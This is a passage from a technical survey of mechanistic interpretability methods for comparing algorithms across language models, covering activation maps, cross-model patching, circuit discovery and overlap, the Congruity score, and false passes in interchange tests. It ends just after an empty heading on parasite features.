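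Models with different starting points need a translation, even if their activations have the same number of dimensions, because training could have assigned any direction to a given piece of information. *PRISM* (2026) describes a typical way to fit one between a smaller and a larger model. The researcher gives both models the same harmless inputs, records their activations A_S(x) and A_R(x), and fits a linear map so that

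A_R(x) ≈ W A_S(x) + b

*PRISM* first reduces each model's activations to their main directions of variation, so the map between them has fewer parameters to estimate. It then uses the map to move steering directions between models. A steering direction is a difference between two activations, so the offset b cancels and only the matrix W is needed.

Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, patched between models that had almost nothing in common except their architecture. Each model had 125 million parameters and had learned a single language from its own collection of text, with its own vocabulary. To connect two of them, Zhou and colleagues gave the models several thousand sentences and their translations, took one vector per sentence from each layer, and solved

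minimise ‖XW − Y‖² subject to WᵀW = I

The rows of X are the sender's vectors, and the rows of Y are the receiver's vectors for the translated sentences. The condition on W restricts the map to rotations and reflections. The nearest vector in the other model almost never belonged to the right translation without the map, but with the map it did for 89% of test sentences at the final layer.

They then tested whether facts would carry over. The English model read, for instance, "The capital of France is", while the German model read the same sentence in German about another country. They replaced the German model's activations at the last token of the country's name with the rotated English ones, in every layer from a chosen one to the last. They counted the patch as successful if it raised the probability the German model gave to Paris.

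Across five receiving languages, the patch succeeded for 66% to 85% of country pairs. When the donor activation came from the receiving model itself, it succeeded for 76% to 98%. Random activations with the same mean and spread as the sender's succeeded about half the time, and unrotated English activations succeeded less than half the time. The rotation therefore carried information that the receiving model could use.

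Zhou and colleagues describe the result as flipping the prediction, but they count any increase in the probability of the donor's answer as a success, even one from 0.1% to 0.2%. They also chose the starting layer for each language partly to maximise the rotation's success, which may have inflated the rates somewhat. With the starting layer fixed in advance, the English-to-German rate for capitals was 80%, compared with 98% within the German model and 49% for random activations. The rotation also did better than random activations on six other kinds of fact, such as the country of a city or the author of a work, though three of these sets were too small to be conclusive.

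A patch can also raise the probability of the donor's answer without transferring any fact. Zhou and colleagues found this when they tried affine maps, which can stretch activations as well as rotate them. The affine maps had fitted the sentence vectors more closely than the rotations, with about a third less squared error, but they made the patched activations so large that the receiver's probabilities rose for both the donor's capital and its own. If the log-probability of the donor's answer, Paris, rises by 0.4 and that of the receiver's own answer, Tokyo, rises by 0.6, the patch counts as a success even though Tokyo gained more than Paris. A stricter score subtracts the second change from the first, which gives −0.2 here, and the affine maps failed on it. Zhou and colleagues left them out of the main results, but the success rates for rotations still use the looser score.

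The patch's location limits what we can learn about the algorithm. Replacing the activation at a country's name is close to replacing the name in the prompt, so success may show only that the models encode countries in compatible ways. The patch also covers every later layer at that position, so we can't tell whether the English activation supplied the capital or only the country, from which the German model recalled the capital.

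### Why a fitted map has less freedom than a trained stitch

A stitch trained on the receiver's output can succeed with any activation that gives the right label, as when Smith and colleagues connected birds to photographs. A map fitted to activations, as in direct matching, is less likely to succeed this way, because its training doesn't reward finding unfamiliar activations that happen to give the right label.

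Zhou and colleagues used rotations, which have even less freedom because they can't amplify faint directions or discard inconvenient ones. The researchers fitted the rotations on whole sentences, then tested them unchanged on a word in the middle of an unfinished sentence, using a task about capitals that played no part in the fitting. If the rotations had learned a shortcut for matching sentences, it probably wouldn't have helped with this task.

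Matching activations still doesn't guarantee a shared algorithm, as Athanasiadis and colleagues found with the sender that relied on planted pixels. A fitted map can also pass on information that the sender carries but never uses. MAS tests for this by swapping values within the sender, but the experiment with capitals made within-model swaps only in the receiver.

### A close match that the receiver could not use

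Even if translated activations closely match the receiver's own, the receiver may not be able to continue from them. In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, Zhang and Xin (2026) fitted a linear map from the activations of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model to those of the 410-million-parameter model. They first scaled the receiver's activations to length 1, so the map learned direction but not size. The average cosine similarity between translated and real activations was about 0.97, where 1 means that they point in the same direction.

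Both models read the same 396 questions, whose answers required combining several facts from a passage. Zhang and Xin replaced the larger model's activations at layer 16 with translated activations from layer 8 of the smaller model, then checked whether the right answer appeared anywhere in the larger model's output.

| Activations at layer 16 of the larger model | Share of outputs containing the answer |
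|---|---|
| Its own, untouched | 0.088 |
| Its own, written back by the same procedure | 0.088 |
| Translated | 0.003 |
| Translated and rescaled to normal length | 0.008 |
| Translated, from the wrong question | 0.006 |
| All zeros | 0.003 |

Writing the model's own activations back changed nothing, so the procedure itself did no damage. The translated activations were far too short, with an average length of 0.85 compared with 68.70 for the receiver's own. Correcting the length barely helped, which suggests that their direction was also wrong in a way that mattered.

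But this is weak evidence about whether the models share anything, because the larger model could hardly do the task even without a patch. It answered 35 of 396 questions correctly, a score of 0.088, and the patches lowered that to about one question in one case and three in the other. The experiment could detect damage, but it had little chance of detecting useful information. Even when the smaller model passed on what it had read as ordinary text, the larger model scored only 0.083. Activations from the wrong question did about as badly as those from the right one, so the scores do not show whether the translation preserved anything specific to a question. Zhang and Xin acknowledge the low baseline and limit their conclusion to this pair of models and this kind of map.

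There is also evidence that a better map might have worked. Chen and colleagues combined two small Pythia models into a hybrid that still predicted text reasonably well, although they had not trained its map on the output either. They used different models and a different task, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### What a failed patch can mean

A patch can fail even when two networks share an algorithm, and the simplest cause is a difference in scale. Suppose both networks compute x + y and then add z, but the receiver stores 10(x + y) and divides by ten later. On the input (1, 2, 3), the receiver holds (30, 3). On (4, 5, 9), the sender holds x + y = 9 in its first slot. If the researcher copies this value without translation, the receiver holds (9, 3) and outputs 0.9 + 3 = 3.9, when the algorithm predicts 9 + 3 = 12.

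Errors of direction are harder to notice. The activations (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but they have opposite effects if the receiver's next layer responds only to the sign of the second number. A large component common to all inputs can make the average similarity high even when the map gets the part that affects the receiver wrong. In the Pythia experiment, the map also accounted for about 88% of the variation in the scaled activations, so a common component can't fully explain the high similarity. But the remaining 12% could include directions the receiver is sensitive to.

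Low similarity, on the other hand, doesn't rule out a successful patch. Laubrock compared activations with a score that is 1 when two sets have the same arrangement, even if one is rotated. For the Gemma 3 models on the authorship task, the median score between base and post-trained versions was only 0.20 to 0.31 at the position where the answer forms. Yet in the smaller of these models, patching the positions after a negated statement at layer 20 transferred 97% of the improvement. (The scores come from different prompts, and the base model gave little probability to either of the two permitted answers, so this comparison is rough.)

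A patch can also give the receiver a combination of values that it never produces itself, even if each part is normal for one of the two models, as in Laubrock's hybrids. The patched model may perform worse or better than either original for reasons that have little to do with how either one normally does the task.

Finally, the patch may come too late or cover too little. By layer 16, the positions after Laubrock's texts already contained information from the receiver's own activations for the text, so replacing those activations at that point could not remove it. Zhou and colleagues had a similar problem in a preliminary test within a single model, where they replaced the last token's activation at one layer with the activation from a prompt about another country. The log-probability of that country's capital rose by only about 0.07, a relative increase of about 7% in its probability. Although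 a model shares an algorithm with itself, the patch had almost no effect until they moved it to the country's name and extended it over several layers.

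## Comparing circuits across networks

A patch can fail because it covers too little of the computation. Researchers can instead look for all the components and connections that matter for a task in each of the two networks, then compare the results. They call such a subset of a network a circuit, and it suffices for the network's behaviour on the task.

### Finding a circuit and checking it

In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) looked for the circuits behind ten tasks in five language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They treated a transformer as a graph whose nodes are its attention heads and MLPs. Each component adds its output to a running total that later components read, so an edge runs from every component to every later one. A researcher can change the value that travels along one edge without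 changing the others.

The search needs pairs of inputs that call for different answers. To study how models make verbs agree with their subjects, Hanna and colleagues paired clean inputs such as "The keys on the cabinet" with corrupted ones such as "The key on the cabinet". For this pair, performance, m, is the probability of plural verbs minus the probability of singular verbs. An edge matters if m changes when that edge carries its value from the corrupted run. Testing each edge separately would take one run per edge, so they estimate the effect of the edge from component u to component v:

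effect ≈ (u's corrupted output − u's clean output) · (gradient of m with respect to v's input)

Two forward passes and one backward pass give these quantities for every edge at once. Estimates based on a gradient are accurate only for small changes, so Hanna and colleagues average the gradient over several points between the clean and corrupted inputs. The circuit consists of the edges with the largest estimated effects in either direction, including edges that work against the right answer.

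Because these are estimates, the researcher has to check the circuit by intervening. The network runs on the clean input, but every edge outside the circuit carries its corrupted value. This amounts to an interchange intervention on everything except the circuit. If the network's performance is m when intact, m_C in this run, and m_∅ when every edge is corrupted, the circuit's faithfulness is

F = (m_C − m_∅) / (m − m_∅)

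If m = 0.8, m_∅ = −0.7 and m_C = 0.6, then F = 1.3/1.5, or about 0.87. F can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out edges that hinder the task. Hanna and colleagues kept the smallest circuit whose F reached 0.85. On average, the circuit for verb agreement contained 0.71% of a model's edges, and the one for answering questions about object colours contained 3.00%.

A faithful circuit shows where the computation takes place. To identify the algorithm, the researcher still has to work out what each part does, and one circuit may fit more than one algorithm.

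### When two circuits correspond

For two circuits in the same network, the simplest comparison is their overlap, the number of edges or components they have in common divided by the number that appear in either:

overlap = |C₁ ∩ C₂| / |C₁ ∪ C₂|

Overlap requires both circuits to draw on the same list of components, which networks with different architectures don't have. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) points out that a head's position within its layer is arbitrary, so even in two networks with the same architecture and training data, there is no reason to expect the third head of layer 5 to do the same job. Reordering the heads in a layer along with their weights doesn't change what the network computes, but it could reduce the overlap between the old and new circuits to zero. Overlap is therefore a safe way to compare circuits only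 for two tasks in one network, or for a model and a version fine-tuned from it.

A researcher comparing separately trained networks has to compare the roles that their components play. The box-tracking circuit that Prakash and colleagues found in Llama-7B has three groups of heads: one detects the right object's position, one passes that position on, and one fetches the object. A second network could do the same with different heads in different layers. To correspond to Llama's circuit, its circuit should have groups that fill the same roles and are connected in the same order.

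If heads in two networks play the same role, intervening on them should also have the same effect. Suppose the question in the base input is about the first object in the list, and the question in the source input is about the third. If the researcher replaces the output of the position-passing heads in each network with their output on the source input, both networks should answer with the third object in the base list. This is the interchange test again, with roles as the variables and groups of heads as the sites. Without it, the claim that two heads play the same role depends on how the researcher labelled them.

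Some roles do recur across models. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) cites earlier research that found "successor heads", which move one step along an ordered sequence, in GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and several other models. But its own experiments on indirect-object identification, the task in the example about Ann, Tom and the milk, give a reason not to match heads by appearance. Among models with about a billion parameters, both the heads that carried the causal signal and their type of attention pattern differed from model to model.

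Labels can mislead even within one network. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) compares GPT-2 small's circuits for two versions of these sentences that differ in the order of the names. One head copies the right name into the prediction in both versions, but the signals it responds to are completely different, with a negative cosine similarity. Matching heads by their general role would miss this difference. Two heads in different layers, one from each version's circuit, carry closely matching signals, and matching heads by position would miss this pair.

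*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits for modular arithmetic are 52% to 82% similar in structure across the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families, but cautions that this is too little evidence to call any pattern universal. Any such percentage depends on how the researcher pairs the components, and similar wiring does not establish that the paired components compute the same thing.

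### Components that every task uses

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether a task uses the same circuit from one example to the next and whether that circuit differs from those of other tasks. Faithfulness does not establish either property. They studied five models on six tasks, including addition, indirect-object identification and multiple-choice science questions. For each example, they selected the 10% of components with the highest importance scores. A task's circuit consisted of the components selected for at least half of its examples.

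Consistency here is the share of each example's circuit that the task's circuit covers. Specificity is the drop in accuracy from removing a task's own circuit, minus the average drop from removing the circuits of the other five tasks.

| Parts of the network | Consistency (median) | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Individual MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

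Circuits made of whole components were consistent from one example to the next, but removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own. Neuron-level circuits were specific to their task, though few of the same neurons mattered across examples. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLPs. One of the three shared heads sent most of its attention to the start-of-text marker on every task.

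Setting a component's output to zero, as Li and Subramani did, can disrupt a network for reasons unrelated to the task, because later layers then receive values they normally wouldn't. Hanna and colleagues criticise earlier studies for using this method. But Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions when they replaced each output with its average, so the lack of specificity is probably not just a result of using zeros.

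Li and Subramani point out that earlier studies treated shared components as evidence of a shared algorithm. In one of these studies, GPT-2 medium's circuits for indirect-object identification and for a task about coloured objects shared 78% of their attention heads. But shared components may be necessary for almost anything the model does. Researchers who find similar parts in the circuits of two networks should therefore check whether those parts also appear in the circuits for an unrelated task.

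The circuit found also depends on the method used to find it. Li and Subramani applied two standard methods to the same task in the same model, and the resulting circuits had an average overlap of only 0.23. With one of those methods, the circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. Comparing two networks therefore requires using the same method on both, and the conclusion is safer if it also holds with a second method.

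### One task, several mechanisms

Circuit comparison usually assumes that each network has one circuit for the task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) show in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that the usual discovery procedure returns one circuit even when the examples use different mechanisms. They found circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for addition, for a version of the box task, and for an equal mixture of the two, keeping the top 5% of edges each time.

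| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither task's circuit works on the other task, and the negative score means the addition circuit did worse on boxes than the fully corrupted network. The circuit from the mixture works on both tasks, but it is evidently two circuits combined, because 15% of its edges are only in the addition circuit, 55% are only in the box circuit, and 28% are in both. High faithfulness is therefore not evidence that the examples share a mechanism.

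Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks by changing the wording, difficulty or subject matter, and found a separate circuit for each variant. They tested whether one variant's circuit was as faithful on a second variant as the second variant's own circuit. They compared 136 pairs across three models.

- In 43 pairs, each circuit worked on the other variant.
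- In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did.
- In 7 pairs, neither circuit did.

Some failures were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Others may have been small, because any shortfall greater than sampling noise counted as a failure. When a circuit transfers in only one direction, one mechanism may include the other, or the two may partly overlap. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence for different mechanisms, and none of them came from addition or completing repeated sequences.

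It is risky to speak of "the" circuit for a task when comparing networks, because a network can use different mechanisms on different inputs. Suppose two networks both have mechanisms P and Q, but one uses P for most sentences and the other uses Q. A researcher would find different circuits, even though the networks differ only in when they use each mechanism. A researcher could also wrongly conclude that two networks match because their circuits, which each combine several mechanisms, have the same list of roles, when the networks apply those roles to different examples. Researchers therefore need to specify which inputs a comparison covers.

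Rai and colleagues suggest grouping examples before looking for circuits. They score the importance of every edge for each example, cluster examples with similar scores, and find a circuit for each cluster. They treat the clusters as hypotheses and test whether the circuits are faithful on different examples. A researcher comparing two networks could also check whether both divide the examples the same way. The networks don't need to have any components in common for this check, but they could divide the examples alike and still process each group differently.

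Overlap poorly predicts whether one circuit can replace another. In the study of variants, the median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in only one, and 0.45 for pairs that failed in both. In Hanna and colleagues' study, circuits for grammatical tasks overlapped with each other only slightly more than with circuits for non-grammatical tasks such as recalling capitals (medians of 0.15 and 0.11). Yet they performed other grammatical tasks better than the non-grammatical ones.

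### Two models that agree on what to represent

A study of two coding models illustrates how networks can be alike without sharing an algorithm. *What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on 58 Python concepts and 57 Rust concepts, such as loops and imports.

For each concept, Wilam wrote one set of prompts that used it as code and another in which its keyword appeared only in a comment, a string or a name. He counted a neuron as active if its value exceeded 0.5 in size. If A is the set of neurons active in all the code prompts and B is the set active in all the others, then the concept's dedicated share is

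|A without B| / |A|

Wilam ranked the concepts by this share in each model. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.638 for Python and 0.673 for Rust, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. This comparison doesn't require matching neurons between the models, because each ranking uses only one model's neurons.

Agreement between Qwen and DeepSeek is moderate. In Python, simple keywords such as "import" and "break" had a much larger share on average than control structures such as loops in Qwen (0.314 against 0.090), while control structures had a slightly larger share in DeepSeek (0.151 against 0.144). Dedicated neurons were most common around layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen and in layers 6 and 7 of 32 in DeepSeek. For some keywords, the number of active neurons rose sharply in Qwen's second and third layers but stayed near zero in DeepSeek until about layer 10.

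Wilam concludes that the models agree on which concepts receive dedicated circuitry, but not on where that circuitry is or how it develops across layers. Even the agreement on concepts is far from a shared algorithm. These circuits are sets of neurons with no edges between them. A ranking can show that both models reserve more neurons for one concept than another, but not what those neurons compute, which components read them, or what would happen if a researcher changed them.

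The ranking also has a simpler explanation. Wilam suggests that a concept's share depends largely on how ambiguous its keyword is, which is a property of the programming language. Two networks could rank the concepts similarly because both process the same ambiguous keywords, even if they resolve the ambiguity differently.

The differences between the models are no better evidence about their algorithms. Two networks can compute the same variables at different depths, and depth isn't part of an algorithm unless the researcher includes it. Wilam tested whether the dedicated neurons affect predictions by setting them to zero, but only for Qwen on Python. Four concepts passed clearly and two passed marginally. The keyword "break" failed because removing random neurons had a greater effect than removing the dedicated ones. Removing smaller sets of neurons had no measurable effect, even though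 a probe could identify the concept with more than 97% accuracy.

### Comparing algorithms without naming them

Matching roles requires someone to interpret both circuits, which is slow. Sun and Toneva's method, Congruity, is meant to test whether two networks share an algorithm before anyone has interpreted either. It is based on the idea that two algorithms are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. A researcher can't list every implementation, but can produce some by altering parts of a network that don't affect its behaviour on the task, which should leave the algorithm unchanged.

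The researcher starts with networks 1 and 2, and repeats the following steps many times:

1. Make two altered versions of network 1 and two of network 2.
2. Record the activations of all four on the same inputs.
3. Check whether the first version of network 1 is at least as close to the second version of network 1 as it is to a version of network 2. If so, count 1.
4. Do the same for network 2.

The distance between two sets of activations is the error of the best linear map from one to the other. Sun and Toneva limit how much the map can amplify its input, and take the larger of the errors in the two directions. If p₁ and p₂ are the proportions of repetitions that count 1 for each network, then

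congruity = 1 − |p₁ + p₂ − 1|

If the two networks have the same algorithm and the altered versions sample its implementations fairly, a version of network 1 should be closer to another version of network 1 than to a version of network 2 about half the time, and likewise for network 2. Then p₁ and p₂ are both about 0.5 and congruity is about 1. If versions of each network are always closer to each other than to versions of the other network, p₁ and p₂ are both 1 and congruity is 0. Proportions of 0.95 and 0.92 give a congruity of 0.13.

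An ordinary similarity score has no natural threshold for calling two networks the same. Congruity provides one by comparing the difference between the networks with the differences among altered versions, which must share an algorithm if the alterations were harmless.

The formula can give a perfect score to two very different sets of implementations. If p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0, congruity is 1. This could happen if the versions of network 1 were almost identical and those of network 2 were scattered around them in many directions, each closer to the versions of network 1 than to the other versions of network 2. Reporting p₁ and p₂ separately would reveal such cases.

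### Calibration on six known algorithms

Sun and Toneva first tried Congruity on their networks for detecting permutations, because they knew which algorithm each network used. They had written the six procedures in RASP, a programming language whose programs can be compiled into transformers. One procedure sorts the list and checks that the differences between neighbours are all equal. Another sorts it in descending order and adds to each number its position, counting from zero. For [3, 1, 2], this gives [3, 2, 1] and then [3, 3, 3]. Equal values mean the list is a permutation. One of the counting procedures replaces each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list, then looks for duplicates.

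The 100 networks for each procedure were trained to respond to interventions in the same way as the compiled program. They had 2 to 6 layers, 2 to 8 attention heads and activations of 32 to 2,048 dimensions.

Congruity was high between networks with the same procedure and low between networks with different ones. It averaged 0.43 within the group of four sorting procedures and 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups. Sun and Toneva take this as a sign that congruity can also measure how closely two algorithms are related, and the sorting procedures do share their first step.

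The average of 0.43 may overstate this relation. Sun and Toneva describe it as the average of a four-by-four square of scores, which would include the four scores that compare a procedure with itself. If those four were close to 1, the average between different sorting procedures was about 0.24.

### GPT-2 and Pythia on indirect objects

Sun and Toneva then studied indirect-object identification. Earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 small and medium use one circuit for this task and Pythia models of all sizes use another. Larger Pythia models need more components, even though the interpretation is the same, so a useful test has to disregard differences in circuit size.

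In each model, they replaced the outputs of the attention heads outside the circuit with those heads' outputs on a sentence in which the two names were swapped. They made ten versions of each model this way and compared activations on 200 sentences. Congruity was high within each family (0.73 and 0.92) and low between them (0.13), which agrees with the earlier circuit studies and is good evidence that the score detects more than equal outputs.

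Pythia-160M with GPT-2 medium and Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small fit the pattern less well, as both pairs scored higher than expected. Sun and Toneva cannot explain this, though they suggest that the heads that copy names may have similar representations.

They also used Congruity to compare two tasks within GPT-2, predicting the next word in ordinary text and identifying a word's part of speech from examples. Congruity was 0.48 across all types of next word, and clearly higher when the next token was a full stop, question mark or closing bracket. They had expected this increase because predicting such tokens depends mostly on grammar. Since the baseline was already 0.48, a middling score is hard to interpret without a comparison.

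### What the theorems establish

Sun and Toneva support the method with three theorems. They define the distance between two interpretations as the largest distance from any implementation of either one to the nearest implementation of the other. They also measure each interpretation's spread, the greatest distance between any two of its implementations.

Under the first theorem, two interpretations can't be further apart than the distance between the networks' activations, plus the spread of each interpretation, plus some allowances for approximation. Similar activations therefore imply similar interpretations, but only if each interpretation is specific enough to have a small spread. The one-step algorithm that goes straight from input to output has the largest possible spread, so the theorem gives no useful bound for it.

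The second theorem gives a minimum distance between the interpretations. They must differ if the networks' activations differ by more than the allowances for the difference between the networks' outputs and for the error in linearly mapping each layer's activations to the output and the output back to the activations.

However, a lemma in the paper's appendix shows that, under the same assumptions, the distance between activations never exceeds these allowances. If each network's activations are close to a linear re-expression of its output, and the outputs agree, then the activations must be close to linear re-expressions of each other. The minimum distance that the second theorem guarantees is therefore never above zero, so the theorem as stated cannot prove that two interpretations differ.

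The third theorem connects the distance between interpretations to the score. If two interpretations are far apart, each network should usually be closer to its own versions than to the other network. Exceptions occur when an interpretation's implementations have widely scattered activations, or when networks with different interpretations happen to have similar activations. The theorem does not establish how common these exceptions are in real models, so confidence in a low score has to come mainly from the experiments.

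### How far sampling makes up for linear similarity

Congruity depends on linear similarity between activations, the kind of evidence that interchange interventions were meant to improve on. Grant's transformers, for example, had similar activations after their first layer, but he could not transfer the count between them. Similarity scores also reflect information that a network carries but never uses.

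Suppose two networks compute x + y + z, one using the intermediate values (x + y, z) and the other using (x, y + z), and both also keep copies of x, y and z that they never use. A linear map can calculate either network's intermediate values from the other's copies, so an ordinary similarity score would treat the networks as almost the same. Sampling several versions of each network partly solves this problem.

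To apply Congruity, the researcher replaces the unused copies with values from other inputs. Two versions of the first network still agree on x + y and z, although their copies no longer match. The second network can no longer supply x + y, because its copy of y is wrong and its working values contain y only as part of y + z. Each network is now closer to its own versions than to the other network, and congruity is near 0, as it should be.

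This works only because the researcher knew that the copies were unused. Sun and Toneva point out that identifying unused components doesn't require finding a full circuit. Finding the smallest circuit is computationally intractable, but the researcher needs only a set of components that can be altered without affecting the behaviour, and the usual importance scores can identify one with little computation. But the two methods that Li and Subramani tested disagreed about which components matter, and a component that is irrelevant to one variant of a task may be essential to another. If the researcher alters a component that the network needs, the altered network may no longer implement the same algorithm.

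Altering the networks too little is also a problem, because if the versions of each network are nearly identical, each network will be closest to its own versions. Any two networks that differ will then get a congruity near 0, even if they share an algorithm. The versions have to vary about as much as independently trained implementations would. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that the choice of alterations also determines the level of detail at which they compare algorithms.

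The calibration leaves this requirement largely untested. For the permutation task, Sun and Toneva had 100 separately trained networks for each procedure, but for GPT-2 and Pythia they had ten altered versions of each model, all with the same weights. The calibration shows that Congruity works when the implementations are diverse, but not that altering unused heads makes them diverse enough. The high scores within each family suggest that they were diverse enough for this task. But Sun and Toneva used the same circuit studies to guide the choice of heads and to judge the result, so the result's agreement with those studies is not fully independent evidence.

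Congruity also never changes a variable that the networks use. The researcher intervenes only on components that should make no difference, then compares the remaining activations on ordinary inputs. A high score is evidence that both networks compute linearly related values, but it does not show that changing one of those values would have the same effect in both. If two networks store the same variable in formats that no linear map connects, the score may wrongly suggest that they differ. A high score also does not identify the algorithm, so a researcher who wants to know whether GPT-2 small and medium both use a particular variable still has to specify that variable and intervene on it in each model.

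## How a matched-variable test can pass without shared computation

A network can pass an interchange test for a variable that it never computes. The second adding network, which holds (x, y + z), failed the test for x + y. Suppose training had also left a copy of y in a third slot that no later layer uses. The state would then be (x, y + z, y), and the network would still output the sum of its first two slots.

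A researcher can define a new coordinate u as the first slot plus the third, so that u equals x + y on every input. Changing u while keeping the second and third slots fixed changes the first slot by the same amount. The base (1, 2, 3) gives the state (1, 5, 2), with u = 3, and the source (4, 5, 9) has u = 9. Setting u to 9 changes the first slot to 7, and the network outputs 7 + 5 = 12. The algorithm that adds x and y first also gives 12, since it adds the base's z to the new sum, 9 + 3. The two outputs match for every pair of inputs, so the IIA is 100% with a simple linear map.

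The first adding network also scores 100% for x + y, and the value can be moved between the two networks. For this base input, moving 9 from either network into the other gives 12. A researcher would conclude that the networks share an algorithm, although the extra copy does not change how the second network adds.

The value of u is read from two slots, but changing u alters only one of them. A rotation must read and write along the same directions, so it cannot do this exactly. But if the network stores the copy as 10y, a rotation can come within 0.2 of the predicted total for any digits, and rounding then gives that total exactly.

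Most published evidence about false passes comes from single networks, so its implications for comparing two networks are largely a matter of inference.

### Maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that if researchers place no limit on the alignment map, any algorithm for a task will pass the interchange test in any network that meets five conditions:

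1. It is possible to list all the inputs, as with texts or digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, there is some activation that leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in suitable layers, to hold the algorithm's variables in order.
5. The network gives the right answers on ordinary inputs.

Under the second condition, every input has its own activation, so a sufficiently flexible map can use the activation to look up what the algorithm would output after each swap. The third condition lets the map produce an activation that leads to that output. This works even if the network doesn't compute the variable anywhere. The original second adding network avoids this problem only because it breaks the second condition. Transformers with random weights almost always satisfy that condition, if rounding is ignored.

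The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but training might not find it. The paper's experiments tested this by comparing rotations with nonlinear maps built from reversible neural networks. On the same-or-different task, rotations gave a much lower IIA in the third layer of a small trained network than in the first, as in the original DAS experiments. The nonlinear maps gave nearly perfect IIA in every layer. They also reached over 80% on an untrained network, where chance is about 50%. For an algorithm that first copies one of the objects, IIA stayed near 50% even with nonlinear maps, apparently because these maps were not powerful enough.

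The language models were tested on indirect-object identification, using an algorithm with one variable for whether the two names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Of the four Pythia models, only those with 160 and 410 million parameters had learned the task, but the nonlinear maps could align the algorithm with all four. The alignment was perfect when the models had random weights. The largest model began to do the task after about 3,000 training steps, yet an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect IIA at every stage of training. With rotations, IIA rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy.

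Geiger and colleagues, in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, reply that the maps the theorem requires look contrived, and that the experiments found them strikingly hard to learn. They were hard to learn for the algorithm that copies an object, but not for the one for names. A more convincing reply comes from another of the paper's experiments, in which IIA was low when the test sentences used names absent from the map's training. The map had evidently learned something about particular names that did not generalize.

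With these maps, the 410-million-parameter model and an untrained copy would both pass the test for the same algorithm. Comparing their ordinary outputs would rule out this pair, but not a pair such as GPT-2 and Pythia, which both do the task though they seem to use different circuits. A flexible enough map could presumably make each model pass the test for the other's algorithm.

### Directions that are unused and directions that are silent

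False passes can also occur with rotations, even when the researcher swaps just one direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, pointed out that a swap along a direction v works if v differs between the base and the source and can affect the output. It might get these two properties from unrelated directions:

v = (v_disconnected + v_dormant) / √2

The base and source inputs have different values along the disconnected direction, which has no effect downstream. They have the same value along the dormant direction, although changing that value could change the output. If the inputs differ by d along the disconnected direction, the swap adds d/2 along each direction, and only the change along the dormant direction affects the output.

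*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* gives the example of a network that copies its input x. Its three hidden neurons hold (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃, so h₁ has no effect. With 1 as the base input and 5 as the source, replacing the base's component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 with the source's changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The network then outputs 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which is what a successful swap of x should produce. But h₃, which normally carries x to the output, still holds 1. The output changed because of h₂, which is 0 on every ordinary input.

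Makelov and colleagues found what they considered a real case in GPT-2. Using DAS on indirect-object identification, they found a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to carry the position of a name, although an earlier circuit study had found that this layer contributed very little. They found similar directions for factual recall, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in. They also found a direction for name position that passed further tests, this one in the residual stream, the running total that the model's components add to, and they did not reject subspace swaps in general.

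Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed DAS, disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). Makelov and colleagues had tested for illusions by repeating the swap with only the part of v that affects the next layer. If the effect becomes much smaller, v counts as illusory. Wu and colleagues applied this check to h₃ in the copying network, which both sides accept as the right neuron. The output fell from 5 to 1.8, so the check rejected a genuine direction.

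This objection depends on whether the remaining part of v is rescaled. Wu and colleagues left it at its reduced length, but noted that the original code rescales it to length 1. They thought rescaling would make the problem worse, but in this example it restores the output to 5. It also raises the misleading direction's output from 2.6 to 5. The check therefore cannot distinguish the two directions in this network, because it rejects both without rescaling and neither with it.

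Their objection to the evidence from GPT-2 is more persuasive. The directions in the MLP layers had an IIA between 0.0% and 4.2%, although GPT-2 did the task with 91.6% accuracy. Makelov and colleagues instead measured how much the swap changed the gap between the two names' scores. A researcher who relied on IIA would have concluded that these directions did not carry the variable.

The two sides also disagree about what counts as an illusion. One can describe the copying network as computing x − x + x, with two copies of x that cancel through h₂. On this description, the swap changes one of the cancelling copies, and Wu and colleagues regard this as a discovery about the network's structure. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge the description but think it implausible that so many MLP layers would contain cancelling copies of whatever passes through the network.

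The within-network swaps in MAS do not prevent this kind of pass in comparisons between networks, because the misleading direction works within its own network. Two copying networks could exchange x through their silent neurons and pass all four swaps, two within the networks and two between them. The researcher would correctly conclude that both networks transmit x but would misidentify how they do it.

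### Parasite features

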